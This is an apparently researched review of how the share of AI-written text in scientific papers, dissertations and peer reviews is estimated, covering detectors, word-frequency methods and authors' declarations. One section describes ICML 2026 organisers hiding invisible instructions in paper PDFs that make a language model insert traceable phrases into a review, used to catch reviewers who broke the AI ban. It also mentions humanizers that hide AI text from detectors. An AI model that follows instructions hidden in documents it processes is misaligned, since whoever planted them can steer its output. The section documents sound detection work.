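Benchmarks like these use texts that are entirely human or entirely AI, and the two leading detectors hardly differ on them. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both correctly classified all 200 human and all 200 AI texts. They agree less on real texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares them on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human and 10 of the other 500 as AI. The comparison used an older version of Pangram, but it suggests that the choice of detector could change a published share by about a fifth.

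### Biomedicine, economics and philosophy

In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, posted in January 2026, the biologist Richard She used Pangram to scan papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, leaving out the methods sections. None of the 1,000 papers from 2021 that he scanned as a control had a window that Pangram rated as more likely AI than human. Papers from 2022 to 2024 contained almost no AI passages. Of the papers from 2025, 12.4% had at least one.

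In most of those papers, the AI text was confined to a few places. Six of 5,077 papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none disclosed AI use. Richard She then scanned 18 other papers that the same senior authors had published in 2025, and the detector classified only two as fully human. Random errors would not cluster in a few laboratories like this, but errors caused by a house style that the detector misreads could. Scanning the same laboratories' papers from 2021 would show whether that had happened.

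Pangram flagged 32% of papers from South Korean institutions and 26% from Chinese ones, against 7.4% from American ones. This is probably because people who write in a second language use AI more. Detectors have a history of falsely flagging non-native writers, but that explanation is less likely here because Pangram flagged none of a random sample of 1,000 papers from 2021, which must have included many by Chinese and Korean authors.

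Goldsmith-Pinkham used the detector Pangram to scan economics working papers from arXiv and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose series is limited to its affiliated economists. By September 2026, almost 50% of the arXiv papers had at least one 300-word window that Pangram classified as AI, compared with roughly 25% of the NBER papers. Papers from 2022 had almost no such windows in either source. The twofold difference within one discipline shows how much the measured share depends on whose papers a researcher scans. In a follow-up, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026), Goldsmith-Pinkham treats AI writing as a likely proxy for overall AI use. The proxy is loose because an economist may have AI write all the code for a paper and none of the prose.

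*Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl, 2026) used MELD, an open-source detector, because running the papers through Pangram would have cost about five dollars each. MELD scores every word or part of a word. Noichl set a separate threshold for each source of papers so that 1% of its material from 2021 and 2022 would exceed it. That 1% is much higher than the false-flag rate of one in 10,000 that Pangram's maker reports, but Noichl wanted an overall picture and worried as much about missing AI text as about false flags.

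It is unclear what the 12% is a share of. Noichl describes the main graph as showing the share of text above the threshold. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), presents it as the share of published philosophy that involves some AI assistance. If 12% of the text comes from AI, the share of papers with some AI text is probably higher, because few authors would have a model write a whole paper.

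### Doctoral dissertations

The largest of these scans covers about 226,000 dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, nearly all of those filed in the United States between 2019 and May 2026. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran every abstract through Pangram, which flagged AI writing in 29% of those from 2026. The share was 1.7% in 2023 and 18.8% in 2025, according to a Chinese news report by 李 (2026), *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, so this count includes much less light polishing than estimates based on marker words.

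Near-complete coverage removes most doubts about the sample, but an abstract may still not represent the whole dissertation. Gross and colleagues scanned a random sample of complete dissertations and concluded that an AI-written abstract is a good indicator of AI writing in the full text. A human-written abstract, however, does not rule out AI writing elsewhere. Students can write the abstract themselves and have AI write a chapter, which a scan of abstracts would miss.

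Among graduates who had also been undergraduates in the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to go into academia and 16% more likely to go into industry. The researchers do not claim that AI use caused this. Students who plan to leave academia may care less about how they write their dissertations.

The same team scanned philosophy dissertations at the request of Weinberg, who reported the results in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026). The team found AI writing in 7.8% of abstracts from 2025 and in 11.1% of those available so far from 2026. The right dissertations were hard to find. Searching the database for "philosophy" in any subject field returned about 300% too many, while searching by department returned only one philosophy dissertation from Stanford in ten years. Weinberg notes that the philosophy rate is about a third of the rate in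 the sciences, but the team used a newer version of Pangram for the philosophy scan, so some of the difference may come from the software.

### Correcting the arXiv figure

unslop (2026), which makes a detector of its own, scanned the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers from ten fields. It has an interest in showing that its product works, but it explains its method in unusual detail. It used the first version of every paper, because authors can revise arXiv papers years later and might add AI text to a paper dated 2023. It then set its threshold so that 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022 would exceed it. In the most recent complete quarter, which ended in mid-2026, about 32% of new papers did.

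In unslop's own tests, the detector caught 85% of AI-written academic texts. With q = 32%, f = 0.4% and d = 85%, the equation for the true share gives:

β = (0.32 − 0.004) / (0.85 − 0.004) ≈ 0.37

Flagging 32% of papers implies a true share of about 37%. The false positive rate is based on only eight flagged papers out of 2,000, but doubling it would still give 37%. The detection rate matters far more, and if it were 60%, the share would be 53%.

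The equation also assumes that every paper is either purely human or an AI paper that the detector catches 85% of the time, but many real papers are mixed. The 37% estimate is right only if the detector flags a paper with an AI-written introduction and nine pages of human text as often as it flagged the AI texts in unslop's tests. That is unlikely, since unslop gives each paper one score for its full text. Suppose half of the papers with AI text are mixed, and the detector flags only 30% of those. The average detection rate then falls to 57.5%, and the same 32% flag rate implies that 55% of papers contain AI text. The 30% is hypothetical, but any figure below 85% would raise the estimate.

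Another reason to expect a higher share is that unslop took about the same number of papers from every field. Computer science, where it flagged 65% of papers over the year to July 2026, makes up far more than a tenth of arXiv, so weighting the fields by size would raise the overall figure.

### Why mathematics scores 0.7%

Mathematics is lowest in unslop's ranking, at 0.7%. Before scoring a paper, unslop removes equations and references. In a mathematics paper, this leaves the short phrases that connected the formulas, and these look nothing like the scientific English in the detector's training data. The detector might therefore miss a proof written entirely by AI.

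None of the older mathematics papers exceeded the threshold, so the equation gives an AI-written share of roughly 0.7% divided by the detection rate. At the usual detection rate of 85%, AI wrote fewer than 1% of recent mathematics papers, but if the detector catches only 5% of AI-written mathematics, the share is 14%. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth, so little can be inferred from the 0.7%. Even a better scan of the prose would not show whether a person or an AI found the proof, which matters now that AI systems solve open problems.

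The dissertation study found the highest share of any field, 36%, in mathematics and computer science. This seems to contradict unslop, but Gross and colleagues combined the two subjects, and computer science could account for most of that figure. They also scanned abstracts, which contain ordinary prose even in mathematics.

### Why a detector finds 12.4% and word counts find 77%

Richard She and Holzwarth and colleagues both count a paper if AI had a part anywhere in the text they examined, so the gap between 12.4% and 77% does not come from the unit they count. The main difference is how much AI involvement each method needs to detect it. If AI edits a few sentences and adds a "crucial" or an "additionally", the effect on one paper is tiny, but over many thousands of papers such edits clearly change the word frequencies. Pangram flags a window of a few hundred words only if the window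 as a whole looks machine-written. On this reading, 12.4% is the share of papers that still contain a passage in AI's own style, and 77% is the share in which AI changed the wording at all.

The samples differ as well. Richard She's 13 journals include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where AI passages were very rare, while Holzwarth and colleagues used open-access papers from across biomedicine. The choice of papers can change a detector's result a great deal: unslop flagged 56% of quantitative biology preprints, though with a different detector and mostly in 2026. Still, a large gap remains when the papers are more alike:

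| Papers | Flagged by a detector | Estimated from marker words |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, 2025 | 12.4% | 77% |
| Biomedicine, South Korea only, 2025 | 32% | 85% |
| Astronomy on arXiv | 10.7% (year to July 2026) | 54% (2025), 87% (first half of 2026) |

The astronomy row is the most informative because both its figures come from the same archive. It also makes it unlikely that the journals explain most of the gap in biomedicine.

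Detector errors on fully AI-written text cannot explain the gap between 12.4% and 77% either. If the true share were 77%, Pangram would have to catch only about one in six AI-assisted papers to arrive at 12.4%. Even in Epoch AI's imitation test, it caught three quarters of the scientific passages. Most of the 77% must therefore be papers without long stretches of unedited AI text.

One experiment fits this explanation poorly. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged most of the lightly edited abstracts. If most biomedical authors had put whole sections through a similar edit, Pangram should have flagged far more than 12.4% of papers. Perhaps authors have AI fix single sentences, or they rewrite its suggestions. Richard She found more papers with intermediate scores in 2025 than in earlier years, as one would expect if people had revised AI drafts by hand.

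Alternatively, 77% may be too high, perhaps because biomedical papers have grown longer. The contrast is even sharper for 2024, when Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 52% and Pangram found almost nothing. Different definitions probably account for most of the gap, but nobody has yet tested this by running both methods on the same papers.

### Edited text, new models and watermarks

Gross and colleagues disclose that they used Claude to draft parts of their paper and then substantially revised the text by hand. Neither "AI" nor "human" is a correct label for such text. Pangram and GPTZero can label it "mixed", but researchers who count "mixed" verdicts as AI to include edited text will get many more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both detectors rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI. When the researchers counted "mixed"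 verdicts as well, Pangram's false positive rate rose sharply. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they both counted "mixed" verdicts and lowered the required confidence.

Authors can also hide AI text with "humanizers", programs that rewrite it to look human. When Jabarian and Imas tried one in 2025, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most cases. In newer tests, reported in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, fewer than 4% of the rewritten abstracts remained detectable. These results do not prove that detectors are falling behind, because humanizers differ and the texts were not the same, but a scan may miss almost all the AI text that an author has tried to disguise.

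Detectors miss some text from new language models even when nobody has tried to disguise it. Richard She had several models rewrite the abstract, introduction or discussion of ten human-written papers. Pangram classified every section by three of the models as fully AI-generated. It did so for only 7 of 10 abstracts, 8 of 10 introductions and 9 of 10 discussions by GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released weeks earlier. Such misses make trends harder to interpret. The share that unslop flags peaked near 39% in early 2026 and then fell to 32%, which could mean that authors used less AI or that they switched to models the detector recognises less well.

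Most of these numbers also depend on one company, Pangram, which gave Goldsmith-Pinkham $5,000 in credits, gave Gross and colleagues credits and discounts, and helped Richard She get access. None of this suggests that Pangram influenced the results, and the old papers provide a check that it does not control. The greater problem is that Pangram can change its software at any time, and outsiders cannot inspect it. To tell whether a rise from one year to the next is real, researchers would have to rescan the older papers with the current version. MELD avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy and run it again, although Noichl suspects that it is less accurate than Pangram on text from the newest models.

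Watermarks could in principle replace guesses based on style. The company that runs a language model would make the model's word choices follow a secret pattern, too faint for readers to notice, and could later test a text for that pattern. OpenAI has worked on this since 2022. Richard She points out that such watermarks do not survive determined editing, and scientists revise their drafts heavily even when they have nothing to hide. Watermarks would also cover only the companies that chose to use them, and researchers would need a way to test for each company's pattern. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers could leave the watermark out.

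## Peer reviews: estimating a share without judging any single review

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks other researchers in the field to report on whether the paper's claims are sound and important. These reports, called peer reviews, matter far beyond academic publishing. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) point out in *The AI Review Lottery* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change prioritizes peer-reviewed research, courts grant it a special status, and researchers often need it to advance in their careers.

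A peer review is a check on someone else's work, so using AI to write one can replace that check, whereas using AI to polish an abstract leaves the experiment behind it unchanged. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) describes checking a paper as finding its central claims and the evidence for each, identifying unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claims. People can now use AI to produce, with little effort, a report that looks as though someone had done all this. Editors who receive such a report may believe that three experts have read a paper when only two have.

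### The mixture method

Most measurements come from AI research, where conferences review full papers and some publish the reviews. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the text in such reviews AI had written or substantially rewritten. They did not classify any individual review. They treated all the reviews for a conference as a mixture of human and AI sentences, and looked for the proportions that best explained the words in them. The method has four steps:

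1. Collect reviews that people certainly wrote. The researchers used about 40,000 from the 2018 to 2022 editions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all older than ChatGPT.
2. Give a language model the conference's instructions to reviewers, and have it write reviews of papers.
3. For each adjective, record the fraction of human sentences and the fraction of AI sentences that contain it, leaving out technical terms.
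4. Use these frequencies to calculate, for each sentence x in the new reviews, the probability P(x) that human writing would contain its particular combination of adjectives, and the probability Q(x) that AI writing would. Then choose the share β that makes the new reviews as a whole most probable, which means maximising the sum of log[(1 − β) × P(x) + β × Q(x)] over all sentences.

With a single adjective, the method reduces to the earlier equation for the true share. Suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in the new reviews, the AI share is (3 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 10%. The full method estimates the share from all adjectives at once.

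Holzwarth and colleagues had to assume how often AI-assisted papers contain the marker words, whereas Liang and colleagues measured word frequencies directly in AI text they had generated. This method works only if that text resembles what reviewers get from their own chatbots.

To test the method, the researchers mixed known proportions of AI text into human reviews written just before ChatGPT's release. The estimates came within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference, and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference. The best of the three detectors they compared it with was off by as much as 6.2 points on the ICLR reviews.

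In the first reviews after ChatGPT's release, the estimated AI share of sentences was 6.5% at CoRL 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The year before, the estimates were between 1.6% and 2.4% for the three conferences with earlier data. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature portfolio showed no significant rise.

These percentages do not include simple proofreading, since the estimate hardly changed when the researchers had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in old reviews. They also condensed old reviews into bullet points and had a model expand the points into full reviews, and the method counted nearly all of the resulting text as AI-written. The method therefore counts a review the same way whether the reviewer found the objections and had ChatGPT write them up or had ChatGPT find them too.

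Patterns in the data suggest that at least part of the AI text came from reviewers who put in less effort. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low self-reported confidence, and among reviewers who replied less to the paper's authors. But Liang and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of this, and a reviewer with too many papers to read might have skipped the discussion even without AI.

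### Two estimates for the same abstracts

The same group later applied the method to 1,121,912 scientific papers from January 2020 to September 2024. A model asked to write a paper from its title would have invented results, so Liang and colleagues had it outline real paragraphs and then write new paragraphs from the outlines. They estimated that by September 2024, AI had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. These figures are now more than two years old, and the computer science figure was probably somewhat low at the time, since the researchers report that their method overestimates small shares and underestimates large ones.

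The choice of prompt is a more serious problem. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) also compared real abstracts with text from a language model, but it produced that text by giving GPT-3.5 existing abstracts with the instruction "revise the following sentences". Its estimate for computer science was about 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that an earlier version of Liang and colleagues' study had estimated 18% for the same kind of abstracts in the same period, early 2024.

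A difference of this size can arise even if both teams count words perfectly, because the estimated share depends on how much AI changes each text, as it did for the astronomy papers. Suppose a word appeared in 10% of abstracts before ChatGPT and appears in 13% now. If a model told to revise abstracts raises the word's frequency from 10% to 20%, the observed 3-point rise is 3/10 of that increase, so the estimated share is 30%. If a model told to write from an outline raises it to 30%, the estimated share is 3/20, or 15%. Geng and Trotta recognised this and called their result the "impact" of language models, not the proportion of abstracts that used them.

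*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) instead uses 48 classifiers, each specialised in one field and one kind of prompt. It estimates that the share of computer science abstracts revised with GPT had reached about 22% by the end of 2023. That lies between the other two estimates but does not settle which is right, because these classifiers also learned from prompts the researchers chose. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) argued in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, the first version of their study of biomedical abstracts, that any method based on AI reference texts requires assumptions about which models scientists use and how they prompt them.

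The tests with known mixtures cannot remove this doubt, because the AI text in them also came from the researchers' own prompts. In the peer review study, the method still worked when Liang and colleagues fitted it with one prompt and tested it with another, and it detected reviews that AI had expanded from bullet points. A twofold error is therefore less likely for reviews than for abstracts, but nobody has compared the estimates with a record of what reviewers typed.

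### Detector counts since 2024

More recent estimates come mainly from detectors. Russo Latona and colleagues ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, the conference where Liang and colleagues found AI text in 10.6% of review sentences. After subtracting the rate of false flags in earlier years, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. They call this a minimum because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that the detector missed.

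Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and AI reviews generated with one model and one prompt. They then applied it unchanged to samples of reviews from later years. It flagged 2 of 3,824 reviews from ICLR 2022 and 2023, 7.3% of those from ICLR 2024, and 20.0% of those from ICLR 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, it flagged 1.7% of reviews from 2024 and 12.3% from 2025. The 2025 journal figure is based on 50 flagged reviews out of 406, so sampling error alone could move it by about three percentage points either way. The sharpest rise at the journal came in the last quarter of 2024, which may be why Liang and colleagues had found no sign of AI text in Nature portfolio reviews from before then.

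In November 2025, after authors complained about AI-written reviews, the maker of the AI-text detector Pangram scanned the reviews for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. The detector sorts texts into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a control, the company ran it on all the reviews from 2022, and it labelled none fully AI-generated.

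| Conference | What the researchers counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews, with a detector trained on 2021 reviews (Shen and Wang) | 7.3% |
| ICLR 2024 | Sentences, with the mixture method (Liang and colleagues) | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | Reviews, with GPTZero (Russo Latona and colleagues) | 15.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | Reviews, with a detector trained on 2021 reviews (Shen and Wang) | 20.0% |
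| ICLR 2026 | Reviews labelled fully AI-generated by Pangram (Emi) | 21% |

The three figures for ICLR 2024 describe the same set of reviews, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. Shen and Wang trained their detector only on reviews written entirely by a model, so it probably misses many model-written reviews that people edited. The rise from 7.3% to 20.0% is better evidence than either number alone, because both come from the same detector. The 20.0% and 21% figures come from different detectors, so the small difference between them does not show that AI use has levelled off.

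The control on old reviews shows that Pangram rarely mistakes purely human reviews for AI, but it cannot show how often Pangram labels a polished human review "fully AI-generated", because nobody had polished reviews with ChatGPT in 2022. Saha and colleagues tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often labelled human reviews as AI-written if a model had polished them. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar. The 21% may therefore include reviews in which a person formed every judgement, and it may exclude reviews that AI wrote and a person reworded.

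### Scores and acceptance

The share matters more if AI-written reviews lead to different decisions than human ones. Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2024, so differences between papers could not affect the result. When a human and an AI-assisted review gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. On average it was 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale.

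To see whether this affected acceptance, they paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had none. The paired papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores, apart from the AI-assisted review's score in one and a human review's score in the other. If the first paper had human scores of 5 and 6, its partner had a 5, a 6 and one more human score. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For papers near the borderline, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

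The pairing controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use AI may be more lenient, or less sure of themselves and so less willing to reject a paper. Emi found that scores at ICLR 2026 also rose with the amount of AI in a review, and concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their judgement, because polishing alone should leave scores unchanged. But if lenient reviewers use AI more, scores would rise with AI use even if the AI only polished the reviews.

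A randomised experiment can avoid this problem. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran one in 2026, which Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The organisers randomly assigned one of two policies to reviewers and papers that could fall under either. The conservative policy banned language models entirely. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft the review.

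The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. The organisers accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing them gave them very slightly better ratings.

The experiment shows that letting reviewers use AI in limited ways is unlikely to change which papers are accepted. It did not test reviews in which AI forms the judgement, which both policies prohibited. Russo Latona and colleagues' result may still hold for such reviews, though it is based on language models from 2023 and on reviewers who chose for themselves whether to use them.

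### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

ICML's organisers also looked for violations of the ban without using a detector, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

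The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer is extremely unlikely to write both phrases by accident. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review in the whole conference. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

They found 795 reviews that broke the rules, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 had to review in return for submitting their own work, and the conference rejected the 497 papers connected with them. Evidence in this field is rarely strong enough to justify penalties against individuals.

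However, the 1% is far too low an estimate of AI use. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but reviewers could easily avoid detection by rewording the answer or copying only part of the paper into the chatbot. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The percentage also has the wrong denominator, because it includes all the reviews written under the policy that allowed AI use. At most about 12,000 reviewers worked under the ban, so the check caught at least 4% of them.

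In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Pangram's estimate was higher, as it rated only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues' two measures of AI use under the ban are both many times higher than the share of reviews in which the organisers could prove it.

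The three measures need not agree. The survey includes reviewers who only asked a chatbot to explain part of a paper, which leaves no trace in the review. But reviewers who broke the rules may have been less likely to answer the survey. Pangram's figure may include permitted help, since ICML's *LLM Policy* made an exception for inadvertent use of AI in tools such as grammar checkers.

In the same survey, 36.5% of respondents under the permissive policy reported using AI in at least one way the policy prohibited, such as asking it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. This may be the most useful figure for judging whether reviews still work as a check, because it concerns whether the reviewer or the AI evaluated the paper, which no detector can measure.

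### When the conference supplies the AI review

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence generated AI reviews itself in a pilot for AAAI-26. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

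The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more nitpicking. Nearly half of the committee members who answered said the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. These are opinions from people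 who chose to respond, so they are better evidence of whether the reviews seemed useful than of whether their criticisms were correct. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

A rising share of AI reviews can come from official AI reviews as well as from reviewers who secretly use AI. In the first phase of AAAI-26, each paper had at least two human reviews and one AI review, so AI produced up to a third of the reviews by design. The share would also be a third at a conference that assigned three human reviewers to every paper if one of the three secretly submitted an AI-generated review. The AAAI-26 organisers knew which reviews came from people, but the organisers of this hypothetical conference would believe that three people had read each paper when only two had.

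An overall AI share can therefore rise while people check papers as carefully as before. To find out whether people still do, researchers would have to exclude the labelled reviews and measure AI use in the rest. That could become harder, because people who have read the official AI review may repeat its objections in their own words. A detector would correctly classify the wording of such a review as human, but the judgement might have come from the AI.

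Usage logs could show more about how reviewers use AI than the finished reviews do. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers, for each paper, to work without AI, with a chatbot and minimal guidance, or with a chatbot and more structured guidance. The system records every prompt and response, so researchers can see whether a reviewer asked the chatbot to explain a term or to judge the paper.

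## Journal articles: what authors declare

Most journals now ask authors what they used AI for, which word counts and detectors cannot show. If authors answered fully, researchers could measure AI use in science without a baseline or a detector. But at most of the journals studied so far, fewer than 6% of authors declare any use of AI.

### What journals ask for

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, ruled out AI as an author and told researchers to declare its use. Journals largely agree on both points. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* reports that all 97 neurology journals whose guidelines mention AI bar it from authorship, and 96 require disclosure. Journals usually bar AI from authorship because someone has to answer for the paper. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted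 Technology*, the policy of the Canadian medical journal BCMJ, explains that chatbots cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy or originality, so the human authors are responsible for both.

Most journals ask authors to declare AI use in the paper itself, but a few ask for the declaration in a cover letter or on the submission form, where readers never see it.

Journals agree less about which uses authors should declare. For meeting abstracts, the American Association for Cancer Research asks for a closing disclosure sentence when AI has produced new text (*Abstract Submission Guidelines*, 2025). Matsubara (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require a declaration if AI revised or edited the manuscript but not if it only checked the grammar, and that authors cannot easily distinguish the two. The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health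 Professions* doesn't ask authors to declare AI use, because its editors have no consistent way to check the answers.

### One declaration for every 40 papers

He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without mandatory disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI. They then applied Liang and colleagues' mixture method to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from these journals. The estimated AI share rose from 2023 onwards, and grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

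He and Bu's title describes this as a failure to curb AI writing, but 96.8% of the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so most were not trying to curb it. The two groups were also less distinct than they look, because He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and by October 2025 nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had no policy in January.

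To count declarations, He and Bu searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for phrases about AI tools, then had a language model pick out the passages in which authors said they had used AI for writing. Only 76 papers contained such a passage. The declaration rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated AI share was about 40 times higher, at roughly 17%. They conclude that one in 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use declares it, compared with about one in 66 in astronomy.

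### How far the ratio can be trusted

Only about 19 of the 4,513 papers from 2025 in the sample declared AI use, which gives the 0.43%. With so few, sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere between roughly 25 to 1 and 70 to 1.

The sample also leans towards open-access journals, because their papers are easier to download. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, avoided this by drawing 12,866 full texts at random from engineering journals, including subscription articles, and then read every document that the search flagged. The share with a declaration was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Four in five of the declarations were in journals published by Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate statement. He and Bu may have missed many of these statements, because they counted declarations in the methods and acknowledgments. Replacing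 their 0.43% with 3.7% would make their ratio about 5 to 1. This is not a corrected ratio, because engineering is only one field and Cokyasar's figure covers all of 2025, but it shows how much the ratio depends on where researchers look for declarations.

Published articles also leave out most of the AI use that authors declare on submission forms. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared AI use for 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open* between September 2023 and May 2025. For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles published in the same journal between January 2022 and March 2025. They found 15 that declared AI help with the writing, or 0.2%. Even if all 15 came from the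 second half of that period, the rate for that half would be about 0.4%, a tenth of the rate on the forms. The form also covers uses such as data analysis, but these make up too few of the declarations to explain the difference.

The two sides of the ratio also measure different things. The mixture method estimates how much of the text AI wrote or rewrote, while the declarations are a count of papers. If the AI side counted every paper written with any help from AI, and Holzwarth and colleagues' 77% for biomedicine held everywhere, the ratio would be about 180 to 1. Using Richard She's 12.4% instead, the share of biomedical papers with a passage that a detector flags as AI-written, it would be 29 to 1.

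Some authors who declared nothing may also have had nothing to declare, since many journals exempt grammar checks. This objection has limited force because proofreading barely affects the mixture method's estimate. Heavier rewording does affect it, and some authors probably consider that language help too. If nine in ten of the AI-assisted papers needed no declaration, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1.

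The figure of 40 is therefore not reliable, but most AI use seems to go undeclared, because rates stay low even where authors must answer a direct question. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covers 49 journals of the BMJ Group, a medical publisher that made the question mandatory in April 2024. Authors declared AI use for 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) reports statements in 2.5% of published articles, including a few that said the authors had not used AI.

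| Where researchers looked | Period | Share declaring AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers in many fields (He and Bu) | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Published articles in *JAMA Network Open* (Wolfrath and colleagues) | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| Published articles on medical education (Ans and colleagues) | First half of 2025 | 2.5% |
| Submission forms at 13 JAMA Network journals (Perlis and colleagues) | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
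| Published engineering articles (Cokyasar) | 2025 | 3.7% |
| Submission forms at 49 BMJ Group journals (AlFayyad and colleagues) | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |

### Declarations compared with detector results

The American Association for Cancer Research ran an AI-text detector on manuscripts submitted to its ten journals from 2021 to 2024, and the results can be compared with the declarations on the BMJ Group's forms. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, a false positive rate of 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections. If authors at the BMJ Group's journals used AI as much as these cancer researchers did, about one in four of those who used it declared it. The detector could not distinguish text AI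 had generated from text it had translated or edited, but this matters little for the comparison because BMJ Group authors also declared translation and editing.

Wolfrath and colleagues compared declarations and detector results for the same papers. A commercial detector, Originality.AI, flagged 195 of the 7,251 articles as more than 10% AI-generated, and only six of those had a declaration in the acknowledgments. Some of the flags must be wrong, since the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles per month before language models came into wide use. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of all the articles, about 120 of the flags would be correct, and the six declarations would cover 5% of those articles.

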